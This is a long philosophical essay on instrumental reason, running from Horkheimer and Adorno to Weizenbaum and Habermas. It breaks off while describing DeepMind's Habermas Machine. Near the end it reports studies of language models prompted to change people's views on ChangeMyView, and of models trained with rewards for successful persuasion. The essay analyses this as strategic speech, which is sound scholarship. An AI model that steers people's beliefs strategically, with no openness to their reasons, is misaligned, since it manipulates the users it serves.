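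Horkheimer's criticism of Bertrand Russell is less convincing. Russell held that ethical judgements have no property like truth, but he also wrote, "What is horrible I will see as horrible." Horkheimer admires him for being inconsistent, and says that a consistent Russell would have to admit that the evil he sees is an illusion. But Russell could be horrified by a massacre, and try to stop it, without thinking that his horror represents a fact. If Hume is right that a passion represents nothing, horror can't be an illusion. Russell's view does prevent him from saying that a person who feels no horror is mistaken, which is a real weakness.

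In a note, Horkheimer charges Weber with the same surrender. Weber's school distinguished "functional" from "substantial" rationality, and substantial rationality sounds rather like objective reason. But Horkheimer argues that if ultimate decisions are bound to be irrational, as Weber thought, then even substantial reason can only correlate one thing with another, and so is functional too. He values the school's descriptions of bureaucracy but regards Weber's pessimism as a step towards giving up the attempt to define human goals. The criticism is fair about ultimate values, but it understates what Weber's scholar can do for a politician, because showing her that she does not really hold the principle she professes is more than finding means to her ends.

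### A real chance of dictatorship

Horkheimer's main political example concerns people who support democracy because it is useful. In the age of free markets, he says, many people accepted institutions based on human rights as a good instrument for controlling the government and keeping the peace. But if powerful economic groups find it useful to abolish majority rule and have a real chance of success, he says, no one can raise an objection founded on reason, and these groups "would simply be foolish not to take it".

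Some invented figures show what he means. A group of steel and coal companies expects to gain 500 million dollars if a coup succeeds and to lose 400 million if it fails, and puts the chance of success at 60 per cent. Its expected gain is 0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 400, or 140 million dollars. A general can object that the garrison in the capital is unreliable. If this lowers the chance of success below about 44 per cent, the companies can expect a loss and should call off the coup. But a journalist who objects that she will go to prison has not found an error in the calculation.

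But the directors may care about things other than money. If one of them would hate to live in a country without free elections, he has grounds, by subjective reason, to vote against the coup. Horkheimer says that only danger to the group's own interests could hold it back. That is true if "interests" covers everything its members care about, or if he is thinking of people who measure all ends by self-preservation, but a follower of Hume need not do that. The example does show that if none of the directors cares, nobody can tell them they ought to and expect them to see it as an argument.

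A believer in objective reason might not have stopped the conspirators either. Horkheimer concedes that reason has "never really directed social reality". He is presumably less worried about the conspirators than about everyone else. A clerk who thinks dictatorship is wrong may resist it even when resistance doesn't benefit him. If he has learned to regard this belief as a taste, like preferring red to blue, he may wonder why he should risk his job for it.

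### Juliette's rules for crime

Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, a philosopher and composer who was his colleague in exile, take the argument further in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947). They use the example of Juliette, a criminal in the Marquis de Sade's novels about two sisters. Juliette prospers through robbery and murder, while her sister Justine is virtuous and suffers terribly for it.

Juliette advises anyone planning a crime to think about the plan for several days, consider everything that might help or betray him, and weigh it all as soberly as if he were sure to be discovered. She adds that he should make himself callous, because a man with a troubled conscience will not be able to control his face. Juliette believes in science, loves logic, and despises anything people respect without proof.

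Like the embezzling accountant, she plans without making mistakes. Horkheimer and Adorno think she shows what reason permits once it has become "neutral with regard to ends". Such reason sets no goals, so it supports pity no more than cruelty and provides no fundamental argument against murder. They do not conclude that murder is acceptable, but they think Sade, and later Nietzsche, were more honest about the limits of formal reason than the moralists who claimed that it supports kindness.

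Much of the chapter is about Kant, who defined enlightenment as the courage to use one's own understanding without direction from anyone else. Juliette fits this definition. Horkheimer and Adorno find two ideas of reason in Kant. One is a free community in which people overcome their conflicts through conscious solidarity. The other is calculation in the service of self-preservation, and they think industrial society has kept only this one. By the standard of such calculation, a businessman who gave up a profit purely out of respect for the moral law would be a fool.

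They also compare Kant's remarks with those of Sade's characters. Kant says that virtue requires apathy, meaning that one's feelings must not take control, and Juliette's friend Clairwil recommends much the same thing for vice. Kant calls pity a kind of soft-heartedness that lacks the dignity of virtue, and Clairwil calls it a weakness. These parallels prove little, since self-control can serve both good and bad ends. Kant had made this point himself when he said that coolness makes a scoundrel more dangerous.

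A more serious objection concerns Kant's claim that our awareness of the moral law is a "fact of reason". Horkheimer and Adorno answer that facts count for nothing where they do not exist. Justine has this awareness and Juliette seems not to, and Kant has no argument that would give it to her. He could reply that she must have had it once, since she says that only the habit of crime can free a person from pangs of conscience, and so evidently expects beginners to feel them. But a strict upbringing would explain those pangs at least as well as pure reason does.

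If reason is neutral, it doesn't support crime either. Juliette enjoys desecrating holy things even though she thinks there is no God to offend, and Horkheimer and Adorno call this her one remaining superstition. They describe her companion Sbrigani as more advanced, because he puts getting rich first and allows himself pleasures only as occasional breaks. But he can't use formal reason to justify wanting to be rich. Horkheimer and Adorno say that when all feelings count equally, self-preservation looks like the most plausible guide, yet they admit that it is only another natural drive. By this standard, a nurse who stays with her patients in an epidemic is just as reasonable as Juliette.

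So the chapter shows at most that formal reason permits atrocities. To explain why modern societies have committed them, Horkheimer and Adorno argue that rulers could do without respect and mutual love once economic power was concentrated enough. The novel can't do much to support this historical claim, because its author decided in advance that the crimes would succeed.

### What could judge ends now

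Horkheimer had already rejected one possible remedy, a return to Plato or the scholastics, in the 1930s. Shea (2021) explains in *Postmetaphysical Conundrums* that Horkheimer objected that metaphysicians claim to know the whole of reality, which finite people living at a particular time cannot know. He also thought they distract people from misery in this world, and that ruling classes have often presented their own interests as eternal laws of nature.

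Sade's criminals judge purposes by an order in reality, as a believer in objective reason should. Dorval, who leads a gang in Paris, tells Juliette that nature made the strong to rob the weak, and that a weak man who defends himself therefore does wrong. He is wrong about what that order is, but Horkheimer thinks no one is in a position to tell him the right one.

In his 1946 lecture, Horkheimer says, "There is no intellectual way back." People who live and work in an industrial society can't make themselves believe ancient doctrines just because they would be better off believing them. A government that wants to revive such doctrines therefore has to rely on what he calls mass hypnosis. People who accept them will hold them fanatically, as he thought many Germans had done under the Nazis.

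Horkheimer proposes that reason should criticise itself. He says that reason cannot recover unless philosophers explain how it changed from a power to perceive the meaning of things into an instrument of self-preservation. He and Adorno still defend enlightenment. They say in the preface to *Dialectic of Enlightenment* that freedom in society is inseparable from enlightened thinking, and that this thinking must now examine its own destructive side.

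Such an inquiry could teach the ordinary man, who found it obvious that "reasonable" means "useful", that philosophers meant much more by the word for two thousand years, and that its meaning shrank while commerce and industry were rewarding people who could calculate. He would probably stop thinking his definition was obvious, but he would have no proof that the older meaning was better. Astronomers once believed that the planets shaped people's characters, and nobody thinks astronomy is worse for having dropped the idea.

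Self-criticism also needs a standard by which to find fault. Georg Lohmann, whom Shea discusses, poses this as a dilemma. If Horkheimer condemns instrumental reason on a metaphysical basis, he contradicts his own account of how metaphysics came to an end. If he has no basis, his condemnation is little more than a personal protest.

Shea thinks that Horkheimer tried to escape by appealing to "nonidentity thinking", roughly, thinking that stays aware of the gap between a concept and the thing it describes. In a related reading, Yamamoto (2025) argues in *The Formation and Development of M. Horkheimer's Critical Theory* that Horkheimer sees language as a possible means of criticising instrumental reason, and philosophy as an effort to make words adequate to things. Suppose an official signs an order for a "population transfer". A critic who describes four hundred families waiting at a railway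 station with one suitcase each shows how much the phrase leaves out. This is valuable, but the official may agree that her description is better and sign the order anyway. Shea objects on different grounds that Horkheimer ends up treating the gap between concepts and things as a timeless truth, which is a return to metaphysics.

Suffering is a more promising standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1933 essay in which Horkheimer calls the striving for happiness "a natural fact requiring no justification". At the time, he thought that much suffering came from irrational social organisation, because under capitalism people look after their own property and nobody plans for the society they all depend on. This suggests that a society is unreasonable if it causes avoidable suffering, a test that doesn't require a theory of the whole universe.

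But everyone's desire to escape their own suffering does not give Juliette a reason to care about anyone else's. In the 1930s Horkheimer relied on compassion to link concern for one's own suffering to concern for other people's, and in the chapter on Juliette he and Adorno argue that pity cannot withstand the scrutiny of formal reason. Horkheimer therefore needs a richer concept of reason, on which another person's pain is a reason to help whether or not one feels compassion. Without it, he can appeal only to a humane feeling that Hume could share.

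Horkheimer knew that his account was incomplete. Schmidt (2007), in *The Eclipse of Reason and the End of the Frankfurt School*, quotes a letter he wrote to his friend Friedrich Pollock while turning the lectures into a book, which says that what mattered was "a positive dialectical doctrine which has not yet been written". In public he was more defiant, and told philosophers in 1946 that the lack of a way out is no argument against a line of thought. He was right, since a doctor can identify a disease she cannot cure. But he also says that reason suffers from "a kind of disease", and he can't say that without some idea of what healthy reason would be.

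Perhaps Horkheimer made the problem harder than it is by assuming that people can judge ends only by an order in reality. The father who deliberated in the way Wiggins describes worked out that being a good parent meant getting his daughter to keep her promise, without consulting a hierarchy of all beings. Kant's test of whether everyone could act on a principle does not require such a hierarchy either. Neither method would persuade a director who cares only about steel profits, but both show that people can reason about ends without Plato's system and do more than calculate probabilities.

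### Horkheimer's claim about reason

Horkheimer makes one of the three claims about reason, the inclusion claim. If subjective reason is only part of a wider reason that also judges ends, then a person who can only calculate lacks part of reason itself, and it would be misleading to say that he lacks only wisdom. The history of the concept does not establish the inclusion claim, as the example of the astronomers shows. Horkheimer can still accept the first half of the separability claim, that excellent reasoning about means can exist without good ends. His own examples depend on it, since Juliette and the conspirators would not be frightening if they were bad at planning.

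At one point Horkheimer seems to add a version of the dependence claim. He says that subjective reason loses its power "to discover and assert new kinds of content", and he compares it to a razor blade sharpened too often. The comparison suggests that reason eventually becomes a worse tool if people treat it only as a tool. This might be true of a culture over several generations. For example, a government that pays only for research with a predictable return may find after forty years that its scientists have stopped discovering anything. It would not follow that any particular villain plans badly, and Horkheimer did not think so. In the lecture he recalled that the Nazis had applied science "down to the last details of the murder factories".

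## Is the critique of instrumental reason a diagnosis or a standard?

Horkheimer's complaint that reason is diseased can be read descriptively, as a report that modern institutions have come to use reason only to find means, or normatively, as a claim that reason which cannot judge ends is defective as reason. He believed both claims, but the first could be true even if the second is false.

Suppose that in the 1950s the board of a town hospital spent an evening every spring arguing about whom the hospital was for, and whether people with incurable illnesses should have beds. By 1990, the members looked only at a table of costs per patient, and the chairman ruled the old questions out of order. A historian could establish all this from the minutes. Now suppose Hume was right, and the members in the 1950s were only voicing their sympathy and trying to arouse it in each other. The historian's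 findings would still be correct, and anyone who cares about incurable patients could deplore the change. But the members in 1990 would have nothing wrong with their reason, because they would only have stopped consulting a feeling.

If the normative reading is correct, on the other hand, Sade's Juliette would be a defective reasoner even in a country where every board constantly debated its purposes. Only this reading supports the inclusion claim. That claim is about what reason is, not how often people use it, so no amount of evidence from board minutes could establish it.

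### Reason itself or a form of society

If reason does have a defect, it matters where the defect came from. Some readers take Horkheimer and Adorno to mean that reason is domineering by nature. Others think the two men blame a society based on domination, so that a different society could restore reason. *Redeeming Reason*, a 1998 essay from the Institute for Social Ecology, defends the second view and collects the evidence for it.

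In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer says that the world became a world of means because of how methods of production developed, and that people's desire for limitless power comes from "the structure of society" and not directly from human nature. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, he and Adorno say that domination among concepts rests on "domination in reality", so the ranking of ideas into higher and lower reflects a society with masters and servants. The Institute for Social Ecology essay adds that the original 1944 version spoke of "capitalism" and "class society" where later editions have only "the economic system" and "society". The vaguer words probably made it easier to mistake the book for an attack on human reason in general.

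But the two men gave readers other grounds for taking it that way. They end their chapter on Juliette by speaking of the "identity of domination and reason". In the preface, they say that the concept of enlightened thinking and the institutions connected with it both contain the seed of the present decline. They also treat Odysseus, the hero of a Greek epic composed long before there were factories, as the prototype of the bourgeois individual. The most awkward passage for the social reading comes near the end of *Eclipse of Reason*, where Horkheimer says that the disease did not strike reason at some moment in history, because reason "was born from man's urge to dominate nature". Even there, he limits the claim to civilisation as we have known it so far.

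This limit makes the dispute hard to settle. Horkheimer and Adorno think that every society on record has involved domination. If so, we would expect the same history whether society damages reason or reason is domineering from the start. To tell which is true, we would need to observe reason in a society without domination. According to the Institute for Social Ecology essay, both men thought such a society was possible, although Horkheimer gave up this hope later in life. That is good evidence of what they meant, but it does not show that reason would recover there.

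The inclusion claim fits only the social reading. On that reading, a form of society has narrowed reason, so there is a fuller kind of reason that Juliette and the embezzling accountant lack. If reason is by nature an instrument of control, they lack none of it, and anyone who objects to them has to appeal to something other than reason.

### The charge of self-contradiction

Jürgen Habermas, who had been Adorno's assistant in Frankfurt, thought that Horkheimer and Adorno had left themselves nothing to appeal to. His argument in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985) runs roughly like this:

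1. Horkheimer and Adorno argue that reason has become a tool of power and self-preservation everywhere, including in science and morality.
2. If so, their own argument is also such a tool.
3. But they offer it as true, and expect readers to accept it because the reasons are good.
4. So in making the argument they rely on a kind of reason that they say no longer exists.

Philosophers call this a performative contradiction because what people say conflicts with what they have to assume in saying it. A simple example is a man who announces, "I am not speaking."

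Habermas contrasts Horkheimer and Adorno's approach with an older kind of social criticism, in which critics hold a society to the ideals it professes. Suppose a mill owner says his workers are free because they all signed contracts. A critic can use his own ideal against him by replying that a man who signs to keep his children from starving is not very free. But if she also says that freedom was only ever a device for making workers compete, she can no longer complain that they lack it. Habermas thinks Horkheimer and Adorno dismissed all the ideals of bourgeois culture in this way, so they had no standard left by which to criticise anything.

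Defenders of Horkheimer and Adorno deny step 1. They say that the two criticise one form of reason from within, using abilities that this form has not wholly destroyed. Criticism from within is often possible. A statistician can, without contradicting herself, use statistics to show that most of the published results in her field are false. *Eclipse of Reason* ends by saying that the greatest service reason can render is to denounce "what is currently called reason", and the word "currently" suggests that Horkheimer does not mean to denounce all reason. He also says in the book that philosophers should let subjective and objective reason criticise each other, rather than play one off against the other. Yamamoto points out that in an essay from the early 1940s Horkheimer held that the concept of reason had included the concept of criticism from the beginning.

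This reply seems to meet the charge of contradiction, but it is incomplete. The statistician can say which of her methods are sound. Horkheimer and Adorno say that reason contains the idea of people living together freely, but they never explain how it comes to contain this idea or how someone could check that it does. The Institute for Social Ecology essay calls the demand for a secure foundation, itself immune from criticism, an impotent wish. Perhaps it is, but Habermas can ask for much less. He needs only one standard that Horkheimer and Adorno are willing to use and defend, and he had already tried to derive one from the way people give each other reasons in conversation.

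The descriptive reading avoids the problem, because a historian can say that a hospital's board reasons only about costs without implying anything about her own reasoning.

### Honneth on social pathology

Axel Honneth, a later director of Horkheimer's institute, proposed a reading between the descriptive and the normative. In his early book *The Critique of Power*, he largely shared Habermas's low opinion of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. In later essays he defended it as a diagnosis of social pathology, a condition of society that keeps its members from living well even if it treats none of them unjustly.

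In *The Possibility of a Disclosing Critique of Society* (2000), Honneth suggests that *Dialectic of Enlightenment* tries to change how readers see their society rather than prove a theory of history. It uses stories, startling combinations of words such as "culture industry", and deliberate exaggeration to make familiar arrangements look strange, so that readers may see something wrong with them. Horkheimer and Adorno did write that "only exaggeration is true". On this reading they don't contradict themselves, because they are not deducing a verdict from a standard they have already rejected. But they also have no answer to a reader who finishes the book and still likes the culture industry.

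Honneth supplies more of a standard in *A Social Pathology of Reason* (2004). He says the Frankfurt philosophers share the idea that a society goes wrong when it fails to use the reason already present in its institutions and practices. The hospital might be an example. Its nurses still sit with dying patients, and its charter still says that it exists for the sick of the town, but the board decides as though neither fact mattered. The patients suffer as a result, which gives them an interest in correcting the failure.

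This is a standard for judging societies, and it may be a good one, but it tells us little about individual reasoners. A person can reason well or badly in any society, healthy or sick, so the accountant may be a symptom of a social pathology even if his own reason has no defect. Honneth's account also presupposes that the purposes in the charter are rational, not just that the town likes them. Someone who doubts the inclusion claim will doubt that too.

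### Know-how, know-what and a gun for hire

The same ambiguity runs through an argument about computers that began among the people who built them. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he complained that Americans had been boasting of their "know-how" ever since they made the atomic bomb. He thought they were short of "know-what", by which people determine what their purposes are to be. The blog post *QOTD : a lack of “know-what”* (2011) quotes the passage, in which a prominent engineer buys an expensive player piano. Within a week or two it becomes clear that he is fascinated by the mechanism and has no particular interest in the music.

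Wiener's complaint is descriptive, since it concerns what his country had too little of. The word "know" also suggests that people can be right or wrong about their purposes. But the example of the engineer doesn't show this, because someone can collect clocks without caring what time it is and not be mistaken. If know-what is separate from know-how, as Wiener says, then a nation could have any amount of intelligence and still lack know-what, which is the separability claim.

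In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener gives a more practical reason to think about purposes. Machines work so fast that people may not understand what a machine is doing until it has finished, when criticism is too late to help. This argument does not depend on a particular view of what reason is, so even people who take their ends as given would want to be careful about which ones they build into a fast machine.

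Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, took the opposite view of reason from Horkheimer. In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), he says reason is "wholly instrumental" and calls it "a gun for hire", which can serve any goals, good or bad. Reasoning needs premises to start from, and it cannot supply its own goals. Simon applies this to Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. He thinks reason could not have been people's main protection against Nazism, and that having different values and different factual beliefs protected them instead.

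Horkheimer had also said that formal reason could not stop the Nazis. He and Simon agree about what such reason can do, and disagree only about whether it is the whole of reason. Simon doesn't think anything has gone wrong, because in his view reason has never done anything else. To change his mind, a critic would have to show him someone reasoning about a final end in a way that he could not redescribe as working out what other goals require. Describing modern institutions more fully would not persuade him.

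### Weizenbaum on machines and judgement

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that parodied a therapist who mostly repeats the patient's own words. It picked out keywords in what people typed and turned them into questions. Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, describes Weizenbaum's astonishment when others hailed the program as a foundation for automatic psychotherapy. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) grew out of this experience. Weizenbaum took the term "instrumental reason" from Horkheimer. Sarasin (2022), in *Schlecht gealtert* ("Badly Aged"), quotes his statement that he was fighting the imperialism of instrumental reason, not reason itself.

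One of his examples comes from the Vietnam War. According to lecture slides in the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, some scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing did not think it was enough to oppose it on moral grounds, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead. This strongly supports the descriptive reading. The scientists evidently could see that the bombing was wrong, so the example does not suggest that their reason was defective. They lacked a setting in which saying so would count as an argument.

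Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, reports that Weizenbaum also quoted Hannah Arendt's remark that the officials who made policy on the war "did not judge; they calculated". Arendt added that they were irrationally confident that reality was calculable. Even Hume could criticise them for that, since it is a false belief about the world.

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeats from his book that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. But he thought its intelligence would always be "alien" in some human affairs, because it would learn from different experiences than people do. Sarasin takes him to mean that artificial intelligence will never reach the human level, but the response suggests he meant it would be different from human intelligence rather than inferior to it.

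Weizenbaum gives two arguments against handing judgement to computers. The first, which Angus quotes, is that nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, so people ought not yet to give them tasks that demand wisdom. This argument would no longer apply if someone built a wise computer, but the second still would. In a passage that Berry quotes, he allows that computers may reach correct decisions in courts and psychiatry, but says they will always do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

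Suppose a family court must decide where a nine-year-old girl will live. A program compares her with 40,000 earlier cases and recommends her mother. A judge talks to the girl, learns that her mother sits with her after nightmares, and reaches the same decision. Weizenbaum would accept the judge's decision and reject the program's, because the program has never been a frightened child. It is not obvious that the girl should agree with him, especially if the program is right more often than judges are. He made a better objection in 1972, when he wrote that no human being is responsible any longer for "what the machine says", so nobody can challenge it. If the judge is wrong, the father can ask for the judge's reasons and dispute them. But this is an objection to unaccountable decisions, and a court could partly meet it by making an official answer for every recommendation.

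### McCarthy's review

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed Weizenbaum's book in *An Unreasonable Book* and called it moralistic and incoherent. Weizenbaum complained that McCarthy kept attributing the book's positions to "new left" politics, which is no argument against them. McCarthy's better point is that computers should not do a task that should not be done at all, but if psychotherapy is worth doing and a computer can cure people, it is hard to see an objection to using one.

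Weizenbaum replied that cutting into the brain also "cures" some mental disorders, but does terrible harm. A surgeon has to think of a patient as an object while operating, but nobody should lead the patient to think of himself that way, and Weizenbaum feared that therapy by computer would do this. His answer is reasonable. In his response he presents this effect only as a fear, but it is also a prediction that researchers could test. They could ask patients how they see themselves before and after talking to a program, and compare them with patients who saw a human therapist.

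McCarthy also worried about who would decide. Weizenbaum had written that people who know who they are don't need to ask how to act. McCarthy found this menacing because he thought applying it to particular cases would require a priesthood. Weizenbaum answered that he meant the opposite, that people don't need experts to guide them on moral questions. His answer shows that he didn't want a priesthood, but two people may both know who they are and still disagree about whether a lonely man should confide in a machine.

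When McCarthy challenged Weizenbaum to show a way to knowledge other than science, Weizenbaum asked how McCarthy knew that the man he called his father was his father. The example shows that people know many things without doing science, but paternity is a matter of fact. To answer Simon or Weber, Weizenbaum would need an example of someone *knowing* that an end is worth pursuing.

### What Weizenbaum's argument needs

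Weizenbaum's practical conclusion does not depend on the normative reading. It requires only the descriptive claim that people were coming to treat every problem as a matter for calculation, and the ethical claim that some decisions demand wisdom. Neither claim implies that a reasoner without wisdom is defective as a reasoner. Accordingly, Buchanan (1976), in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes the book as being about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do. Weizenbaum accepts the first half of the separability claim when he allows that a computer might be intelligent without limit and still not be wise.

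Weizenbaum would have liked to go further and make judging ends part of intelligence itself. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes his complaint that an "entirely too simplistic notion of intelligence" had dominated popular and scientific thought, and his subtitle, *From Judgment to Calculation*, implies that reason has lost judgement. But if he made this claim, he could no longer say that an unwise computer's intelligence has no limit. His case against automatic judges and therapists is safer without it, because even Simon, who thought of reason as a gun for hire, would have good reason to care who chooses the ends it serves.

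Weizenbaum's critics found gaps in both claims he needs. Angus objects that he describes the spread of calculation without explaining it, whereas Horkheimer and Adorno at least hypothesized that buying and selling accustoms people to treating unlike things as quantities of the same thing. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, whose review Sarasin discusses, thought that the danger lay in the world's power structures, not in the technology, and that appeals to scientists' consciences were therefore a distraction.

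Angus also asks what concept of judgement could overcome instrumental reason, since Weizenbaum says much more about the defects of calculation than about what judgement is. The question matters in practice because a surgeon with one donor kidney and two patients who need it might accept everything in Weizenbaum's book and still not know whether choosing between them requires wisdom or only a good formula.

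## Habermas on reaching understanding and getting one's way

Horkheimer and Weizenbaum left it unclear how people could judge ends. Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) looked for the answer in ordinary conversation. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he argued that people reason both when they calculate how to get what they want and when they try to convince each other that something is true or right.

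### Three kinds of action

The manager of a nursing home needs Saturday off because her son is having an operation. When she works out the quickest route to the hospital, she acts instrumentally, using what she knows about the world to reach a goal without dealing with anyone else. She also needs someone to cover her shift. She could remind a young nurse whose contract ends in June how much she values flexible staff. This would be strategic action, in which a person treats others as factors in her own success. Or she could explain the situation, ask him to cover, and be ready to hear a good reason why he can't. Habermas calls this communicative action, in which people seek agreement through reasons that others can reject.

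The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* stresses that people can often pursue the same goal strategically or communicatively. A strategic speaker talks only to secure a fixed objective, while a communicative speaker may end up with a different aim. For example, if the nurse says he has worked the last three Saturdays, the manager may decide that she ought to ask someone else.

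Habermas thinks strategic action is sometimes acceptable. Markets and large bureaucracies could hardly function if every transaction required sincere agreement about what was good for everyone. But he fears that money and administrative power will take over areas of life, such as democratic politics, in which people need to work out together what they want.

### What a speaker claims

According to Habermas, anyone who speaks to reach an understanding claims that what she says is true, that it is right for her to say it, and that she means it. Suppose the manager asks the nurse, "Could you take my shift on Saturday? My son is having an operation." He might reply that the operation is on Monday, which challenges the truth of what she said. He might say that she shouldn't ask a favour of someone whose contract she is about to decide on, which challenges its rightness. Or he might point out that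 she has been talking all week about a concert on Saturday, which challenges her sincerity.

She can answer the first challenge with evidence and the second with a justification. Argument helps less with the third, because people show that they are sincere mainly by acting consistently with what they say. Usually nobody raises any of these challenges. When someone does, and a quick explanation doesn't settle the matter, the speakers may move to what Habermas calls discourse, in which they examine the reasons for the disputed claim.

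Habermas thinks speakers are obliged to give reasons for claims about what is right, just as they are for claims about facts. Hume might say that the nurse's remark about his contract only expresses a feeling. Habermas can reply that both people treat it as a reason, and that the manager would be missing the point if she answered, "I see that you are upset." This is a good description of how people argue, but it does not yet show that either the nurse or the manager can be correct.

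### Whether lies depend on honest speech

Habermas argues that strategic uses of language depend on communicative ones. If the manager has invented the operation, the nurse gives up his Saturday only because he believes she is sincere. He would be unlikely to believe her if people who gave such reasons were usually lying. Because lying depends on a practice of honest speech, and not the reverse, Habermas concludes that reaching understanding is the basic use of language.

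This seems right about the practice as a whole, but it shows little about any particular speaker. A forger depends on most banknotes being genuine, but he need never earn a genuine one himself. The embezzling accountant likewise relied on other bookkeepers' honesty without adding to it.

Some strategic speech depends even less on the practice. A robber who says "Give me your bag or I'll break your arm" wants his victim to understand and believe him, but he does not pretend his demand is right.

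A defender of Habermas might add that no child could learn what words mean from people who always lied, so every liar must once have taken part in honest conversation. This is probably true, but it explains how the liar is able to lie without showing that she is committed to honesty. The manager's lie is convincing because she knows what counts as a good reason for missing a shift. So the argument gives little support to the dependence claim, since someone can take advantage of other people's honesty without reasoning any worse.

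### Fair argument and Weber's conflict of values

Weber thought that reasoning could not settle conflicts between ultimate values. Habermas thought Weber had identified rationality too closely with mastery of the world, and so overlooked the reasoning people do when they justify rules to each other. Under Habermas's discourse principle, a rule is valid only if "all possibly affected persons could agree as participants in rational discourse".

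Such a discourse has to meet four main conditions. It must not exclude anyone with a relevant contribution, everyone must have an equal chance to speak, the participants must mean what they say, and only the strength of the reasons may move them. Habermas knows that real discussions never fully meet these conditions, but people can use them to judge when to distrust an agreement. If the nurses accepted a new rota because the manager had hinted at redundancies, their agreement is poor evidence that the rota is fair.

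The principle can rule out the accountant's theft without relying on an order in reality, because pensioners could not reasonably agree to a rule that lets bookkeepers steal whatever they safely can. On this view, someone who can only calculate lacks the part of reason that people use to justify their conduct to those it affects. This is a version of the inclusion claim. But the accountant never asked for the pensioners' agreement, and the principle doesn't give him a motive to seek it.

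The principle is harder to apply to the two prime ministers who could secure peace by handing over four hundred refugees. The refugees could hardly accept a rule that allowed this. But the families who would die in the war might also reject a rule that required their country to fight however many people died. Perhaps a fair discussion would produce a third rule that both groups could accept. If not, the principle may exclude both policies and leave the prime ministers without further guidance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the principle mainly identifies invalid rules and cannot by itself show which rules are valid.

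Habermas also leaves many of Weber's conflicts unresolved. He distinguishes questions of justice, whose answers he thinks hold for everyone, from questions about what kind of life is good for a particular person or community. Someone choosing between becoming a monk and becoming a father can discuss the choice with people who know him, but the answer will hold only for him.

Even in questions of justice, Habermas treats agreement as a sign that a rule is valid, not as what makes it valid. The quality of the reasons must therefore matter apart from whether people agree. His procedure doesn't specify which reasons are good, but he expects people to recognise them under fair conditions. Weber could reply that perfectly fair people might argue for years and still disagree. Nobody has observed the conditions Habermas describes, so he can't point to a case that proves Weber wrong.

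### Monti on chatbots

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can produce reasons fluently because they learn to predict text from large amounts of human writing, including many requests, excuses and objections. In *AI Enters Public Discourse*, Paolo Monti (2024) accepts that they write original contributions to public debate but denies that they are communicative agents.

Monti (2026) develops the argument in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* by considering each of the three claims. A chatbot's factual statements derive from other people's texts, and it has no experience of the world to check them against. The rightness of saying something depends on relations between people who share a social life, which a chatbot does not have. Sincerity requires a speaker's actions to match her inner states, and Monti holds that chatbots have no inner states. He adds that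 communicative agents can reconsider the rules they follow, whereas a chatbot whose developers have banned a word cannot contest or revise the ban. He calls chatbots "linguistic machines" because they perform like communicators without being communicative agents.

Parts of this case have weakened since 2024, when Monti wrote that language models had no actions beyond their writing. Models now run programs and carry out long tasks. A model can test some factual claims by running code, and people can compare what it says it did with what it did. The example of the banned word is also weak. A chatbot can write an eloquent complaint about a ban, and a call-centre worker may have no more power than a chatbot to change the script. Monti's claim about inner states would settle the question of sincerity if it were true, but he asserts it more than he argues for it.

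His better point is that a speaker has to answer for what she says. If the nurse discovers there was no operation, he will stop trusting the manager, and she may have to apologise every time they meet. A chatbot that apologises for inventing a reference may invent another in its next conversation, and it has no standing among colleagues to lose. Monti therefore wants people who bring machine-written text into a debate to say where it came from and be ready to defend its claims. This would partly answer Weizenbaum's complaint that nobody is responsible for what a machine says.

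In his later paper, Monti also worries about the companies and governments that control chatbots. If millions of people discuss their needs with a few systems, whoever trains those systems can influence the words people use to think about what they want. Users can't argue with the people who chose the chatbot's vocabulary the way they can argue with the chatbot itself.

### Persuasion on ChangeMyView

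On the internet forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) took 13,504 posts on social and political subjects, all from before 2016, and had three language models write a reply to each. They told each model in the prompt that it had one chance to change the writer's view. They used other programs to estimate which of nine social signals each text conveyed, such as knowledge, trust, similarity or conflict.

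Human comments that won a delta had 84 per cent higher odds of conveying knowledge than those that did not, and 58 per cent higher odds of expressing similarity. Compared with the winning human comments, the models' replies had 47 per cent lower odds of conveying knowledge and 39 per cent lower odds of expressing similarity. But nearly all the models' replies expressed trust in the writer, often by starting with "I understand your perspective".

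Dönmez and Falenska also showed paid raters 100 posts, each with a human comment that had changed the writer's mind and a reply by GPT-3.5-turbo. For 83 per cent of the posts, most raters thought the model's reply was more likely to change the writer's mind. A majority personally agreed with 92 of the model's replies, but with only 66 of the human comments. The raters were guessing what would persuade somebody else, so the study shows only which replies look persuasive. The models are also old, and *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* reports that newer ones are consistently persuasive and that even small ones improve considerably when trained with rewards for successful persuasion.

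Dönmez and Falenska measure wording, though they present their work as a study of communicative action. Habermas distinguishes communicative from strategic action by whether a speaker is open to changing her own aims. The prompt gave the models a fixed aim, so by his definition their replies were strategic, however understanding they sounded. Some of the human commenters may have been strategic too, if they cared more about collecting deltas than about the question.

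### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, is harder to classify because its objective is agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues designed it for small groups who disagree about a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Each member privately writes a short opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and shows the group the top statements. The members rank these and write criticisms of the winner, and the system produces revised statements in the same way.

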